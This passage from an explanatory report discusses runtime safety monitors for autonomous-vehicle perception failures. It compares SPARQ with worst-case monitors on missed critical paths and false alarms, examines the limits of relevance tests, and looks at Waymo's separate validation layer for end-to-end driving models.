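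*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes an early version. When a perception monitor reports a failure, the software builds a plausible alternative scene, such as one with a car where the perception system reported none. It then compares the risk of the planned path in the original and alternative scenes. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues say in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that this approach is too slow to run while driving.

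Their faster replacement, SPARQ, is a neural network trained on precomputed examples. The researchers took recorded traffic scenes and deleted a road user, or added one if nobody was near the chosen place. A planner then chose paths as if that road user did not exist, and software scored each path in the scene that included the road user, using a ranked list of rules with collision avoidance first. SPARQ learned to predict whether a path would count as safe, risky or safety-critical. It can check about 256 paths in 0.024 seconds and suggest a safer one.

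The researchers compared it with worst-case methods. One type works out everywhere a missed vehicle could go and rejects any path that enters this area. Another assumes that both vehicles steer towards a collision. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Monitor | Critical paths it flags | Flags that are correct | False alarms per 1,000 critical paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% | about 360 |
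| Missed vehicle can steer but not change speed | 92% | 35% | about 1,700 |
| Missed vehicle can steer and change speed | 99% | 30% | about 2,300 |
| Both vehicles steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% | about 3,100 |

SPARQ causes far fewer false alarms than the worst-case method, which is the most cautious, but it overlooks 80 critical paths in 1,000, compared with 10 for the worst-case method. In two examples, the worst-case method rejected every path except a complete stop. SPARQ suggested changing lanes in one and driving off the road to get around the missed vehicle in the other.

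### Relevance as one more filter

A relevance test discards errors, so it is a filter with its own decision boundary. SPARQ classifies a path that scores just below 150 as safety-critical and one just above as only risky. The researchers chose these limits by looking at how the scores were distributed.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies a similar test to a simulated air taxi. The air taxi stopped above an obstacle in its landing path. When the researchers moved the obstacle 1 metre further away, out of the path, the air taxi landed normally. Both responses were correct, but a 1-metre error in locating the obstacle could have caused the wrong one.

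Judging relevance also requires predicting where an object will go. When Chakraborty and colleagues scored the training examples, they assumed that vehicles keep to their lanes and that pedestrians continue at the same speed. Uber's software relied on a similar assumption about the woman in Tempe. A monitor trained on such scores may therefore ignore the unusual movements that most need a response.

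SPARQ also works in series with another monitor, which must first report the missed object and its approximate position. If that monitor caught 90% of dangerous misses and SPARQ flagged 92% of those, together they would respond to 83% of dangerous misses. The researchers found that SPARQ also rejected 96% of unsafe paths when there was no perception error, so it has some value as a general check, but it cannot account for a pedestrian whom nothing has reported.

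The safety layer in *Perception Simplex* has a more cautious relevance test, which assumes that an obstacle may accelerate as hard as it can. The test still dismissed 92% of the obstacles in the Waymo recordings as irrelevant. A relevance test removes most of the work and most of the false alarms, so even a small error in it could matter a great deal.

### When one network replaces the pipeline

An *end-to-end* network turns sensor data directly into a path or driving commands. This could remove some gaps, because no hand-built detector discards a score of 0.34 and no tracker waits for a third detection before passing anything on. Weak evidence from several sensors and moments can influence the result.

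Using a single network without separate filters also removes the places where engineers could apply several of the remedies above. There is no later filter to forbid from discarding a clear obstacle. There are also no intermediate object lists, which diagnostic graphs need for comparison and *Perception Simplex* needs to check for missing obstacles. A developer could train the network to output such lists, but the path might not depend on them. Checking the path against an independent map of occupied space is more reliable because it doesn't require knowing how the network chose the path.

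Waymo has kept its onboard validation layer while moving towards larger models. Waymo (2025) describes large "teacher" models whose behaviour it transfers to smaller "student" models that run in the vehicle. The validation layer remains separate from these models. Waymo (2026) calls this layer "non-negotiable" and argues that it is hard to understand how a fully end-to-end system makes decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

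Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it was criticising competitors that rely on a single network. Even so, a network that nobody can fully analyse needs a check that fails in different situations from the network.

Waymo's layer is harder to judge on this point. It uses AI methods such as reinforcement learning, so it has learned boundaries of its own. Waymo has not published proven limits for the layer like those of Depth Clustering, or specified whether it perceives the road independently of the main model.

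Retraining adds to the testing this design needs. The experiment by Terrosi and colleagues implies that Waymo would have to retest the validation layer with each new student model, even if the layer's own software stayed the same.
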